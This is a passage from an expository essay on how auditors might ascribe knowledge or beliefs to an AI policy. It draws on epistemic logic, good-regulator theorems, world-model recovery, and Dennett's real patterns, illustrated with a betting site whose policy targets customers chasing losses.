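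Moses generalizes this into the *Knowledge of Preconditions* principle: if a fact is true whenever an agent takes a certain action, then the agent knows that fact whenever it takes the action. The only condition is that the agent's local state must determine whether it takes the action. A deterministic policy that acts at every step meets this condition. To prove the principle for such a policy, let φ be a fact that is true whenever the policy shows slogan A.

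1. Suppose that the policy shows A at some moment without knowing φ.
2. By the definition of knowledge, there is a possible moment at which the policy is in the same state and φ is false.
3. The state settles the action, so the policy shows A at that moment too.
4. The policy therefore shows A while φ is false, which contradicts the assumption about φ.

Now let φ be "this customer would stake more on seeing A than on seeing B". If φ is true of every customer the policy could ever show A to, then the policy knows φ of each of them, although no part of the policy computes it. A policy can also know φ of a customer and still show them B, for instance if its rule also takes account of complaints.

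The condition about local states matters most for facts the action brings about. Suppose the policy tosses a coin after losses to choose between A and B, and customers stake over $25 exactly when they see A. "This customer will stake over $25" is true whenever the policy shows A. But the policy's state before the toss is the same whichever way the coin lands, so it doesn't yet know whether the customer will stake over $25.

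The principle requires that the policy could *never* show A when φ is false, and an auditor cannot establish that from any number of observations. If the auditor checks 300 offers of A and finds no exception, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

### When the link is only 97% reliable

Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, worked out how much of the principle still holds if the fact is usually, but not always, true when the agent acts. They replace knowledge with a *degree of belief*, the probability that the fact is true given the agent's local state.

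Suppose the site retrains the policy on longer betting histories. A follow-up study classifies 20% of customers as chasers, people who would stake more if shown A. In 1,000 visits, the policy shows A 100 times, 97 of them to chasers. The policy doesn't know, in the strict sense, that each of the 100 visits is by a chaser, since three are not.

Zamir and Moses prove that the policy's *average* degree of belief when it acts equals the reliability of the action, which is 0.97 here. The reason is clear if we group the 100 offers by the record that prompted them. A deterministic policy shows A on every visit with one of these records, so the share of chasers in each group is the policy's degree of belief for that record. Averaging over the groups, weighted by their size, gives the overall share of 97 in 100. The result also holds for a policy that chooses at random, as long as the fact was settled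 before the policy acted.

The average can hide very different policies:

| Chasers among the 100 offers, grouped by record | Degree of belief in each group |
|---|---|
| 97 of 100 | 0.97 |
| 10 of 10, and 87 of 90 | 1.00 and 0.967 |
| 90 of 90, and 7 of 10 | 1.00 and 0.70 |
| 97 of 97, and 0 of 3 | 1.00 and 0 |

In the second row, the policy's belief is slightly below 0.97 for nine offers in ten. Zamir and Moses show that the share of cases in which belief reaches the required level can be arbitrarily small, so an auditor shouldn't require it in every case. In the last row, the policy shows A to three customers who can't be chasers, according to their records.

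Zamir and Moses give a similar example. Alice and Bob must fire together, but each message between them has a 10% chance of getting lost. Alice sends Bob two messages, Bob replies to say whether either arrived, and Alice then fires regardless of the reply. When she fires, Bob fires too 99% of the time, but she occasionally fires after Bob told her he won't. If she held her fire in those cases, the rate would rise to about 99.9%. A betting policy still in training would likewise tend to lose the habit in the last row, because showing B to those three customers would bring in more money.

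Zamir and Moses also limit how uneven the beliefs can be. With 97% reliability, the policy's degree of belief must be at least about 0.83 in at least about 83% of the cases where it shows A. Both figures come from the square root of the 3% error, about 0.17. If the policy had more than 17% doubt in more than 17% of cases, its average doubt would exceed 0.17 × 0.17, or about 3%. An auditor can choose a higher belief that holds in fewer cases or a lower one that holds in more, since the same reliability also guarantees a belief of at least 0.9 in at least 70% of cases, or at least 0.7 in at least 90%.

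None of this yet shows that the policy can pick out chasers. If 97% of all customers were chasers, a policy that showed A to everyone would also have an average belief of 0.97. The result is informative because the base rate is 20%. A policy that picked 100 visits at random would find about 20 chasers, with a standard error of 4, and this one found 97. Its records change the odds that a customer is a chaser from 4 to 1 against to about 32 to 1 in favor.

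The policy is also more informative when it shows A than when it shows B. It showed B on the other 900 visits, and 103 of those (11%) were by chasers, which is not far below the base rate. A judge can therefore say that the policy recognizes some chasers with great confidence but misses half of all chasers.

### Conant and Ashby's good regulator

These results concern single facts about customers. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made a more ambitious claim in the title of their 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity within bounds, as a thermostat does with temperature. If the claim were true, a judge could infer that a policy has a model of people just from seeing that it controls some aspect of their behavior.

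According to Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, Conant and Ashby's proof shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible must be deterministic, meaning that it always responds to a given state of the system with the same action. Conant and Ashby count this assignment of actions to states as a model, even though the regulator could assign the same action to every state.

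For example, suppose the betting site's owners want steady takings instead of large ones, and customers stake exactly the amounts given earlier as averages. Anyone who sees B then stakes $20, whether they have been winning or losing, so a program that shows everyone B has perfectly steady takings. It needs no information about anybody, yet it would pass as a model of the customers.

Some good regulators also fall outside the theorem. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that it covers only regulators that aren't "unnecessarily complex". Suppose the site had a third offer, C, that also brought in $20 from everyone. A program that chose between B and C at random would keep takings just as steady, but it might show B to one customer and C to another with the same record, so it assigns no single action to that record.

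### Regulating sets and belief maps

Virgo and colleagues change what it means to have a model, which lets them prove a theorem that covers every good regulator. Conant and Ashby say that a regulator *is* a model if it resembles the thing it regulates. Under Virgo and colleagues' definition, a regulator *has* a model if an observer can assign beliefs to its internal states so that the beliefs change sensibly as new information arrives.

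They divide the world into an agent and an environment, which take turns and behave deterministically. When the agent is in state x, it takes the action r(x). The environment, in state y, responds by moving to a new state y′ and sending the agent a signal s. The agent then moves to the state u(x, s).

The observer chooses a *good set* G, which contains every combination of agent state and environment state that counts as success. A *regulating set* R is a collection of such combinations with three properties:

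- It contains at least one combination.
- It lies entirely inside G.
- It is closed, meaning that if the current combination is in R, the next one will be in R too.

The agent is a good regulator if such a set R exists, because once the agent and environment are in R, they stay in G forever.

Suppose a simplified betting policy stores only whether the customer won or lost their last bet, and shows A after a loss and B after a win. After a loss the customer is chasing, and after a win they are content. Chasing customers stay and bet if they see A but leave for good if they see B, and content customers do the opposite. Chance plays no part in the theorem, so suppose also that the results of all the customer's future bets are fixed in advance, although the policy has no access to them.

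Let success mean that the customer hasn't left. R then consists of two combinations, "last bet lost, customer chasing" and "last bet won, customer content", each with any list of future results. To check that R is closed, start with a chasing customer whose last bet lost. The policy shows A and the customer bets again. If the bet loses, the customer is still chasing and the policy records a loss. If it wins, the customer becomes content and the policy records a win. Both outcomes are in R, and the same reasoning applies to a content customer.

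A *belief map* ψ assigns to each state of the agent the set of environment states that the observer takes the agent to consider possible. The observer can read one off R:

ψ(x) = all y such that the combination (x, y) is in R

For the betting policy, the customer is chasing in every situation in ψ(last bet lost) and content in every situation in ψ(last bet won).

An observer can't assign beliefs in any way they like. Imagine a reasoner who thinks that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x), takes the action r(x) and receives the signal s. The reasoner can work out every state that the environment might now be in. Call this set update(ψ(x), r(x), s). The belief map is *consistent* if the agent's next beliefs always include the whole of this set:

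update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

The next beliefs may also include other possibilities, which amounts to forgetting something, but they cannot leave out a possibility that the evidence hasn't excluded.

The key lemma is that R is closed exactly when ψ is consistent. Suppose first that R is closed, and take any y in ψ(x). By the definition of ψ, the combination (x, y) is in R. The agent takes the action r(x), the environment moves to y′ and sends s, and the agent moves to u(x, s). Since R is closed, (u(x, s), y′) is also in R, so y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)). This holds for every y in ψ(x), so the agent's next beliefs include every state in the updated set, as consistency requires.

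For the other direction, suppose ψ is consistent and take any combination (x, y) in R. Then y is in ψ(x), so y′ is in the updated set and therefore in ψ(u(x, s)). This means (u(x, s), y′) is in R, so R is closed.

Since R lies inside G, every situation that the agent considers possible counts as success. This gives the theorem that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, updating them on the evidence, and acting so that, according to those beliefs, it will keep succeeding.

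Unlike knowledge in Halpern and Moses's sense, these beliefs can be false. If a customer is content but the site records their canceled bet as a loss, the combination "last bet lost, customer content" is outside R. The observer would say that the policy wrongly believes the customer is chasing, and this explains why it shows A and drives the customer away.

### What the observer has to choose

Virgo and colleagues present their work as a formal version of Dennett's intentional stance and accept that the model depends on the observer as much as on the system. The observer has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, for example whether the site's customer records are part of the policy. The observer also has to choose the goal and then a regulating set, since there may be several such sets.

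In the betting example, each of the observer's choices changes the policy's beliefs while the policy stays the same. If the observer counts every outcome as success, R can contain every combination. The policy then considers everything possible, so it believes nothing in particular about the customer. The observer could instead keep the original goal but restrict R to customers who will lose all their future bets. This smaller set is also closed, because such a customer keeps losing and chasing. After a loss, the policy now believes that the customer will never win again.

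Virgo and colleagues don't think this makes the interpretation arbitrary, because the patterns in the system's behavior that permit it are real. They accept that some of the resulting models are trivial, such as the beliefs their theorem assigns to a doorstop.

The theorem helps our judge less than its title suggests, because the observer supplies the psychology. To check that R was closed, we already had to know that losing makes customers chase and that chasing customers respond to A. The theorem converts this description of the customers into beliefs for the policy. The judge can't use it to determine whether the description is correct, or whether "chasing" is an emotion or only a label for how people bet after a loss.

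The theorem also doesn't fit the kind of evidence that shows an exploit. The policy in the original example gains $10 on average from each losing customer, and some may stake nothing. A single customer who leaves after seeing the right slogan would break the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues write that extending the theorem to systems that involve chance isn't obvious.

### Recovering a probability from a choice between goals

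Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found a way to extract a number from the choices of a system that accepts goals as input. An auditor who applies their theorem may learn something new about the system's environment, whereas an observer needs a description of the environment before applying Virgo and colleagues' theorem.

Suppose that the site replaces the policy with a system that can pursue any goal its operators give it. An auditor wants to find p, the probability that a customer on a losing run who sees slogan A will bet again within the hour. The auditor defines a trial as one occasion on which such a customer sees A, and a success as the customer betting again. The system may choose between two goals:

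- Show A first, and then have *at most* k successes in the next ten trials.
- Show B first, and then have *more than* k successes in the next ten trials.

The first offer affects nothing else. It only commits the system to one goal, so that the auditor can see which it has chosen. The system can't influence how the trials turn out, so its best choice is whichever goal is likelier to come true. If p is 0.7, the probabilities are:

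| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | B |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | A |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | A |

As the auditor raises k, the system switches from B to A at k = 7. A perfect system switches at the median number of successes, which is within one of the average, 10 × p. The auditor divides 7 by 10 and estimates that p is about 0.7. The first offer is enough, so the auditor doesn't have to run the trials or look at any customer data.

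Real systems aren't perfect, so Richens and colleagues describe a system's competence by a failure rate δ. For any goal, the system's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Such a system may choose the less likely of two goals, but only when their chances are close. At k = 7, the less likely goal has about 38/62, or 62%, of the better one's chance. A system with a failure rate of 30% needs at least 70%, so it must still choose the more likely goal. The gap is wider at k = 6, so this system also switches at exactly 7.

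With more trials, the probabilities on either side of the median are closer together, and an imperfect system may switch a little early or late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most:

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the *depth* of the goals, the number of steps the system must complete in order. Each trial takes two steps, because the situation has to arise and the outcome has to follow. The first offer adds one more step, so ten trials have a depth of 21. If p is 0.7 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most 0.15 with 10 trials, 0.05 with 100, and 0.015 with 1,000. Even if the system fails half the time, the error is at most 0.065 with 100 trials.

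The derivation limits how far the system's switching point k can be from the average number of successes. Both "at least k successes" and "at most k successes" must have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is one half for a perfect system. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity falls far from its average, so if k were far from the average, one of these probabilities would be too small.

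The bound is weak for rare events. If 1% of customers close their account after seeing slogan A, the error with 100 trials could be about one percentage point, as large as the probability itself. A system can be competent at all these goals and still have no useful information about uncommon reactions.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler set of questions, in which the system chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If p is 0.7, the probability of ten successes in a row is 2.8%, compared with 9% for two failures in a row and 2.7% for three. The system therefore prefers two failures to ten successes, but ten successes to three failures. The auditor takes 2.5 failures as the break-even point, solves p¹⁰ = (1 − p)^2.5, and estimates p as 0.72.

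Their test environment had 20 states, 5 actions and randomly generated transition probabilities. They trained systems on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. Every system failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked on average. For systems trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. For systems trained on 500 steps, it stayed above 0.15, because asking more questions can't reveal what a system hasn't learned.

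The systems in this experiment planned with an explicit model of the environment. The experiment therefore confirms that an auditor can recover such a model from a system's choices alone, but not that a system trained without a model acquires one. The theorem covers any system that is competent enough, however its engineers built it.

### What the recovered numbers say about knowledge

The theorem shows that anyone who could question a competent system could work out the probabilities from its choices. It doesn't show that the system plans with them, and Richens and colleagues explicitly decline to make deeper claims about what such a system knows.

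It also requires the auditor to know that the system would do nearly as well as possible at these goals, and testing that on customers would take far more trials than measuring p directly. However, Richens and colleagues note that the auditor can instead assume that the system chooses nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*. The auditor can then use the same questions to recover that model, whether or not it is accurate. If the switch comes at k = 9 in ten trials when the true p is 0.7, the auditor can say that the system overestimates how many customers will bet again. The result is closer to what we mean by a belief, but this version assumes from the start that the system has a model.

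The environment must also have a finite number of states, the system must be able to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities must not change. Customers don't fit these conditions well, because they tire of slogans, which changes the probabilities, and some close their accounts and never return. An auditor could deal with the departures, but not the changing tastes, by treating the stream of new customers as the environment.

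### Systems that look only one step ahead

The error bound is useless for goals with a single step, and Richens and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible. Even if a system is perfect at every goal it can reach or miss immediately after its next action, its choices place no limit on any individual probability.

To choose well one step ahead, a system only needs to know which action is more likely to work. Suppose it wants customers on a losing run to bet again, and it shows them A rather than B. This choice is optimal if A works 70% of the time and B 50%, or if A works 2% of the time and B 1%. It is also optimal if A and B work equally often, whatever that probability is. The proof uses this last case. If every action has the same effects, every choice is optimal, so the system's choices are compatible with any value of p from 0 to 1.

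The auditor can infer from the choice that A works at least as well as B, but not how well either works. In the question about ten trials, by contrast, the system has to compare p with a number the auditor sets.

### When part of the customer is hidden

Richens and colleagues assume that the system observes the complete state of its environment, but a betting site records its users' bets, not their feelings. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to environments whose states are partly or wholly hidden, and to systems that choose their actions at random.

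The result is weaker when the system can choose at random. If it tosses a coin for its first offer every time, it still has at least half the best possible chance of success for any k. But the coin tosses contain no information about p, so the extension requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the auditor can use simpler goals, such as choosing between a series of successes and a series of failures, and that the error then shrinks faster as the goals get deeper.

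The method still works when the system can't observe the true state, which seems strange. Suppose the true state is whether the customer feels an urge to win money back, which the system can't detect. The auditor asks it to choose between goals such as "of the next ten customers who feel the urge and see A, more than six bet again" and "at most six do". The system can pursue either goal by showing offers at random, since it will eventually show A to ten customers who feel the urge. It may never find out which customers those were or whether it succeeded. Its only real decision is which goal to choose, and to choose well it needs information about how people with the urge respond.

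This works only because the goals mention the hidden state. If they mention only what the system can observe, such as stakes, the system can perform perfectly on all of them without any information about the urge. In Cifuentes's extreme case, every state of the environment looks the same, and the best choices don't depend on the hidden probabilities. Which probabilities an auditor could recover in less extreme cases is still open.

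To show with this method that a system has information about a *feeling*, an auditor must therefore set goals in terms of the feeling. To judge whether the system is competent at those goals, the auditor needs a way to tell who has the feeling without relying on the customers' bets, perhaps by interviewing the customers.

### Why a policy with one goal usually falls outside

The betting policy doesn't accept goals, and its only inputs are the eight records, so the auditor can't raise k and wait for the policy to switch. Each of the policy's eight decisions shows at most that one offer brings in as much as the other. The policy also looks only one step ahead, to the stake that follows its offer.

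Training a policy to maximize each customer's total stakes over a year wouldn't be enough. Such a policy might need a lot of information about how people react over time, but its rule would still be the best one for many different sets of probabilities. If showing A after losses is best when 70% of customers bet again, it is probably still best when 75% do, and the policy would behave the same way in both cases.

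Richens and colleagues compare this with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a system's goal from its behavior in a known environment. Researchers can fully determine the goal only by observing optimal behavior in several environments. Similarly, they can fully determine the environment only by observing behavior under several goals.

The behavior of a policy with one goal can still reveal a quantity if one of the policy's inputs varies in the right way. Suppose the site pays a fee each time it shows A, the fee changes daily, and the policy receives the fee as an input and has learned to maximize stakes minus fees. It will show A to losing customers when the fee is below $10 and B when the fee is above $10. An auditor who sees it switch at $10 can infer that its choices reflect a $10 difference between what A and B bring in, but not whether the amounts are $30 and $20 or $110 and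 $100.

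## Checking that the ascribed knowledge is a real pattern

An observer who may choose both a system's goal and the situations it could face can nearly always find some beliefs that fit its behavior. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) proves an extreme version of this, in which the observer can always ascribe to the system the belief that it will fail at its goal unless it acts exactly as it does. That belief fits any behavior, so it doesn't explain why the system behaves as it does. The paper leaves open what makes other ascriptions more productive, but Dennett had already proposed an answer in *Real Patterns* (1991). Roughly, beliefs are real if ascribing them lets us describe and predict behavior more briefly than we otherwise could.

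Dennett sought a middle position in a debate about whether beliefs exist. He compares a belief to a center of gravity, which is a mathematical point rather than a piece of matter, but which physicists find too useful to give up. He contrasts this with the center of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, a point that is just as well defined but of no use to anyone.

### Bars in a field of dots

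To explain what makes a pattern real, Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made every frame by printing ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, which gives five black bars, but it printed some dots in the wrong color at random. One frame is nearly perfect, two have errors in a quarter of their dots, and the last has so many errors that nobody can see the bars.

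The crudest way to send someone one of these frames is as a *bit map*, which lists every dot in order as black or white. This works for any frame and takes 900 bits. For the nearly perfect frame, a message such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except dots 57 and 88" is much shorter. Dennett defines a pattern in some data as real if there is a description of the data shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of random data as data without any such description.

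The saving shrinks as the errors increase. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, even an efficient list of the errors takes about 730 bits, so the message is shorter than the bit map only if the sender can describe the bars in fewer than 170 bits. In the last frame, the errors take up as much space as the bit map, so adding the description of the bars makes the message slightly longer than the bit map. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a similar demonstration by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, who compressed six checkerboard images, each noisier than the last. The images were 65 KB each before compression and 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB after.

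A sender might try to cheat by naming the frames A to F and transmitting a single letter. Dennett replies in a footnote that the letter is useful only to someone who has the code book. A general system would need a name for every possible frame, and there are so many that the longest names would take 900 bits.

People see the bars easily because their visual systems detect edges. If someone rewrote a noisy frame as a string of digits, hardly anyone would notice a pattern, although the data would be the same. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game after a glance but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random, whereas novices find both equally hard. Observers' abilities affect which patterns they notice, but not which descriptions are shorter than the bit map.

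### Jones and Brown

The definition allows several real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on what the next dot will be. Jones relies on the plain bars and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but he has to work much harder on each prediction.

Suppose Jones and Brown make even-money bets of $1, and Jones is wrong a quarter of the time. He gains an average of 50 cents per bet, and Brown gains 90 cents. If Jones can make 100 bets in a day and Brown only 50, Jones earns an average of $50 a day and Brown $45. Brown may say that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, but Jones can cite his winnings as evidence that it is real.

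The same can happen when people interpret a person. Jones and Brown might ascribe somewhat different beliefs to a woman called Ella and so make different predictions about her. Each might be right on some of the occasions when they disagree, with neither able to see how to improve. Dennett thinks that no deeper fact would then settle which of them is right about her real beliefs, even if only one of them foresaw a life-or-death decision of hers.

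However, he doesn't think every interpretation is acceptable. If Ella fires a gun and an interpreter insists that she thought it was unloaded, because some fantasy made her mistake the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, the interpretation has failed. Each excuse adds to the description length, because it is another exception the interpreter has to write out.

People who care only about prediction can partly avoid this problem. The Bactra Review points out that Dennett discusses reproducing one particular signal exactly, which is harder than reproducing the statistics of the process behind it. A random series of coin tosses is incompressible, but anyone can produce a statistically similar series by tossing a coin. For the statistical task, researchers have proved that the smallest model with all the predictive power the signal allows exists and is essentially unique. That model only sorts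 past records by the futures they predict, so a judge would still have to decide whether to call one of its groups "customers who want their money back". Jones may still have good reasons to use a simpler model.

### Chess in the Game of Life

Dennett extends his argument from patterns of dots to beliefs using the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is played on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. A cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbors are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell turns on or stays on. Otherwise it is off.

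Anyone can predict the grid perfectly by applying this rule to every cell, but there is often a quicker way. A five-cell arrangement called the *glider* reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four ticks. Another arrangement, the *eater*, can destroy a glider that runs into it and then repair itself. An observer who knows about gliders and eaters can predict what a large region will do without calculating every cell, though stray debris may make the prediction wrong.

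Engineers could in principle build a computer out of such parts. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing version would need about 10^13 cells, which at a millimeter each would fill a screen three kilometers across. That computer could run a chess program. Someone who didn't know this would see a faint glow, like a galaxy. Someone who knew, and had worked out which arrangements of cells stand for which moves, could predict the likely result by asking what a good player would do next, instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

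The shorter method can go wrong, since the program may play badly or debris may break the machine. But it saves an enormous amount of work. Dennett thinks we save just as much when we predict that a person will duck if someone throws a brick at them, rather than tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from nerve to nerve.

### Between structures in the head and the eye of the beholder

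The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this predictive success was not enough to make beliefs real. He held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see dimly in behavior also exists more sharply in the brain, as structures like sentences in an inner language. Errors and distractions blur the pattern in behavior, just as the printing errors blurred the bars. On his view, we could not say that a policy knows anything about people until someone had found the corresponding structure inside it.

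Dennett answers with another set of frames, made by scattering black dots most densely around five evenly spaced lines. He then repeatedly moved a small window, three dots high, to a random place and changed the dots inside it to their majority color. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although no step specified an edge. Close inspection can distinguish these frames from the first set because their edges are more often slightly out of place. Dennett argues that someone organizing the data may reasonably ignore this difference and describe both sets as bars. Selection can likewise produce systems that follow a good rule without containing a statement of it, as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics.

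At the other end of the range, Dennett places the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thinks the pattern exists only in the eyes of those who see it. On this view, people may agree that talk of beliefs predicts well because they encourage one another in the practice. Dennett asks how Rorty would then distinguish such talk from astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns. Dennett's own answer is that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrology's patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others".

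Dennett calls this mild realism. Donald Davidson's position is close to it, but Davidson compares rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same temperature in different units. Jones and Brown disagree about what Ella will do, yet Dennett accepts both of their patterns.

Paul Churchland accepts that beliefs are useful for prediction but expects neuroscience to replace them with something better. Dennett calls this a hunch, because a more exact description may be too cumbersome for anyone to use. Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, considers this unfair to Churchland, who wants a complete account, however long, that dismisses nothing as noise. Champagne still sides with Dennett, because physics also relies on short descriptions. Newton's laws, for example, are valuable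 because they save astronomers from listing where each planet was every night.

### The test on a log of 10,000 offers

The judge can apply the definition by doing a calculation. Suppose the betting site's language model has chosen between two offers on 10,000 visits, and an auditor wants to send a regulator the exact list of its choices. The regulator already has the customers' records and the slogans displayed at each visit. Sending the raw log takes one bit per choice, or 10,000 bits.

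The auditor can instead send a description of how the system chooses, followed by a list of the exceptions. The *minimum description length* principle is to prefer the description for which the total is smallest. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, writes the sum as follows, where M is the description, or model, and D is the data:

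total length = L(M) + L(D | M)

Suppose the description is right for 95% of the 10,000 visits. An efficient code uses fewer bits for common events than for rare ones. Each of the 500 exceptions takes log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 4.32 bits, and each of the 9,500 regular cases takes log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.074 bits, for a total of about 2,864 bits.

The auditor might use a plain rule, such as "A after a loss, else B", which fits in 200 bits at 8 bits per typed character. Or the auditor might write that the system wants larger stakes and believes that people try to win back their losses. Suppose this takes 600 bits, plus 50 bits for each situation to say which available offer appeals to the wish to win back losses. These figures are only illustrative. A situation is one combination of a product, such as poker or football, and the slogans available for it.

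| Description | Total for one situation | Total for forty situations |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Plain rules, 200 bits per situation | 3,064 bits | 10,864 bits |
| Psychological description, 600 bits plus 50 per situation | 3,514 bits | 5,464 bits |

With one situation, the plain rule is shorter, and mentioning beliefs adds 450 bits without making any prediction more accurate. The plain and psychological descriptions are equally long at four situations. With forty, the plain rules take more space than the log they describe, while the psychological description takes little more than half as much. Psychological vocabulary is therefore worth using only when one statement about people covers many cases that would otherwise need separate rules.

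The test also rules out ascribing to a system the belief that it must act exactly as it does. The auditor would have to list every action to state that belief, so the description would be at least as long as the log.

Being shorter than the raw log is a low standard, though, especially when the log is long. With 100,000 offers, the forty plain rules would total 36,640 bits and easily qualify as a real pattern, although the psychological description would still be 5,400 bits shorter. An auditor should also try a description that doesn't mention customers. If the system shows offer A on 95% of 10,000 visits, whatever the customer's record, "nearly always A" takes about 2,900 bits, and neither of the other descriptions is needed.

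Accuracy matters more in longer logs. Suppose the psychological description has exceptions in 6% of cases rather than 5%. Over 10,000 offers, the extra exceptions add about 410 bits, far less than the 5,400 the description saves. Beyond about 130,000 offers, they add more than it saves, so the forty rules give the shorter total. An auditor with a huge log may therefore favor a long list of precise rules, as Brown would, even though the short description is much easier to use.

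### What the costs depend on

The totals depend on conventions for encoding descriptions and their errors. Gładziejewski gives the example of the string 0110111001101110, which takes 16 bits to write out. Ignoring the instruction to repeat, "Repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits but gets ten digits wrong, and "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits but gets two wrong. Counting one bit for each error, he gets totals of 16, 12 and 10 bits, so the last description is best. But if a sender had to specify the position of each error among the sixteen digits, at 4 bits each, that description would also take 16 bits, the same as writing out the string.

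The string in the example is 01101110 written twice, so it has an 8-bit description with no errors that isn't among the three candidates. As Gładziejewski notes, no program can calculate the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary string. A judge can only compare the descriptions that somebody has thought of, and a psychological description may be the shortest of these only because nobody has tried hard enough to find a simpler rule.

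If two programming languages can both express any computation, the shortest description of the data in one is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in the other, because the sender can include a translator. The choice of language therefore matters less as the data increase. But for a 10,000-bit log, the translator may well be longer than the descriptions, so this limit is little help to the auditor.

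**The length of the psychological description leaves out the code book needed to read it.** The auditor can write "people try to win back their losses" in 600 bits because the regulator already knows what people are, what losing money is, and how it tends to make people feel. The auditor would have to explain all of this to a reader without that background, which is the same difficulty as naming the frames A to F. If the explanation took another 20,000 bits, the total for forty situations would be 25,464 bits, far longer than the log.

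The psychological vocabulary can be reused across many systems. With forty situations, the psychological description saves 4,536 bits compared with the raw log, so an auditor who examined five such systems would recover the 20,000 bits. People also use the same vocabulary all their lives to predict their neighbors. This reuse justifies the vocabulary as a whole, but not its use for this system. The auditor should therefore write the plain rules in ordinary English as well, with access to the same words. Otherwise the psychological description may be shorter only because it could use words that the plain rules could not.

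### When the system doesn't use the pattern

A short description of what a system does may not correspond to anything the system uses. Suppose the site had no language model, and a simple program followed forty separate rules, one for each situation, written by a marketing team that understood gamblers. The log would be identical, and the psychological description would still total 5,464 bits. The auditor would have found something real, since the forty rules have a common source, but that source is the marketing team. The lookup table of stored replies, if anyone could build it, would allow an equally short description for the same reason.

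Bennett tries to deal with such cases by letting us ascribe beliefs only when doing so unifies instances of behavior that nothing simpler unifies. If an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, that one rule covers the behavior, and we have no reason to say that the animal wants food.

In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett doubts that this settles the matter. A description that one theorist thinks unifies the cases may seem to another to be "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms", a list of separate reflexes. The program with forty rules is such a list. But Dennett and Bennett agree that the shorthand is trustworthy when it is reasonable to expect more responses of the same kind than anyone has yet observed, for example because the system's learning or evolution would tend to produce them.

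The auditor can test this by adding a forty-first situation. The list has no entry for it, so the program either stops or does something unrelated to the customer's losses. If the system again picks the offer that appeals to people who want their money back, the psychological description has predicted a choice that the list could not. Philosophers call a pattern *projectible* if it holds in new cases like this one. Champagne reports that the philosopher Don Ross, in developing Dennett's account, requires projectibility in addition to an efficient description.

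### Millhouse's criterion

Millhouse objects that Dennett's test measures the wrong description. To find chess in the Game of Life, an observer needs both a theory of chess and a scheme for translating arrangements of cells into moves. The test counts the saving from the theory but does not limit the complexity of the scheme.

An observer can find chess anywhere with a complicated enough scheme. For example, the observer could photograph 80 successive clouds and write a code book that assigns each photograph to one move of a famous game. Under that code, the clouds "play" the game perfectly. But a player typically has about 30 legal moves, so specifying each move takes about 5 bits, and specifying all 80 takes about 400. The code book supplies all of those bits.

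Millhouse's *Really Real Patterns* (2021) therefore proposes that a system really has a pattern only if a short program can carry out the interpretation. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where he then worked, the more complex the interpretation needed, the less real the pattern is likely to be. As an example of reading too much into data, he cites researchers who, as a warning to other neuroscientists, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that seemed to correlate with taking another's perspective.

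*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* defines an interpretation of a physical machine as a computer by two functions. One maps each state of the machine to a state of an abstract computer, and the other maps each input to the abstract computer to an action an experimenter can take on the machine. What the machine would do given some other input must match what the abstract computer would do. Among the interpretations that meet this requirement, the best is the one that the shortest program can express. The code book for clouds fails because it covers only the 80 moves that occurred and doesn't specify how the clouds would have answered a different opening.

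An outside judge can't fully apply this criterion, because they can't check how simply a policy's internal states correspond to beliefs. But the judge also has to interpret behavior. For example, to say that the system offers customers who have lost money "whatever appeals to winning it back", the auditor has to decide which slogans have that appeal. "Recoup what you dropped" obviously does. If the system chose "Weekend special", the auditor could claim that weekends remind people of past wins and count that slogan too.

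Such decisions can hide a lot of information. In the example with forty situations, the auditor allowed 50 bits to specify which offer has the appeal. If the explanations took more than about 163 bits each, the psychological description would be longer than the raw log. As a safeguard, people who haven't seen the system's choices can sort the slogans beforehand. If they agree with one another and their sorting still predicts what the system does, the pattern doesn't come from the auditor's rationalizations.

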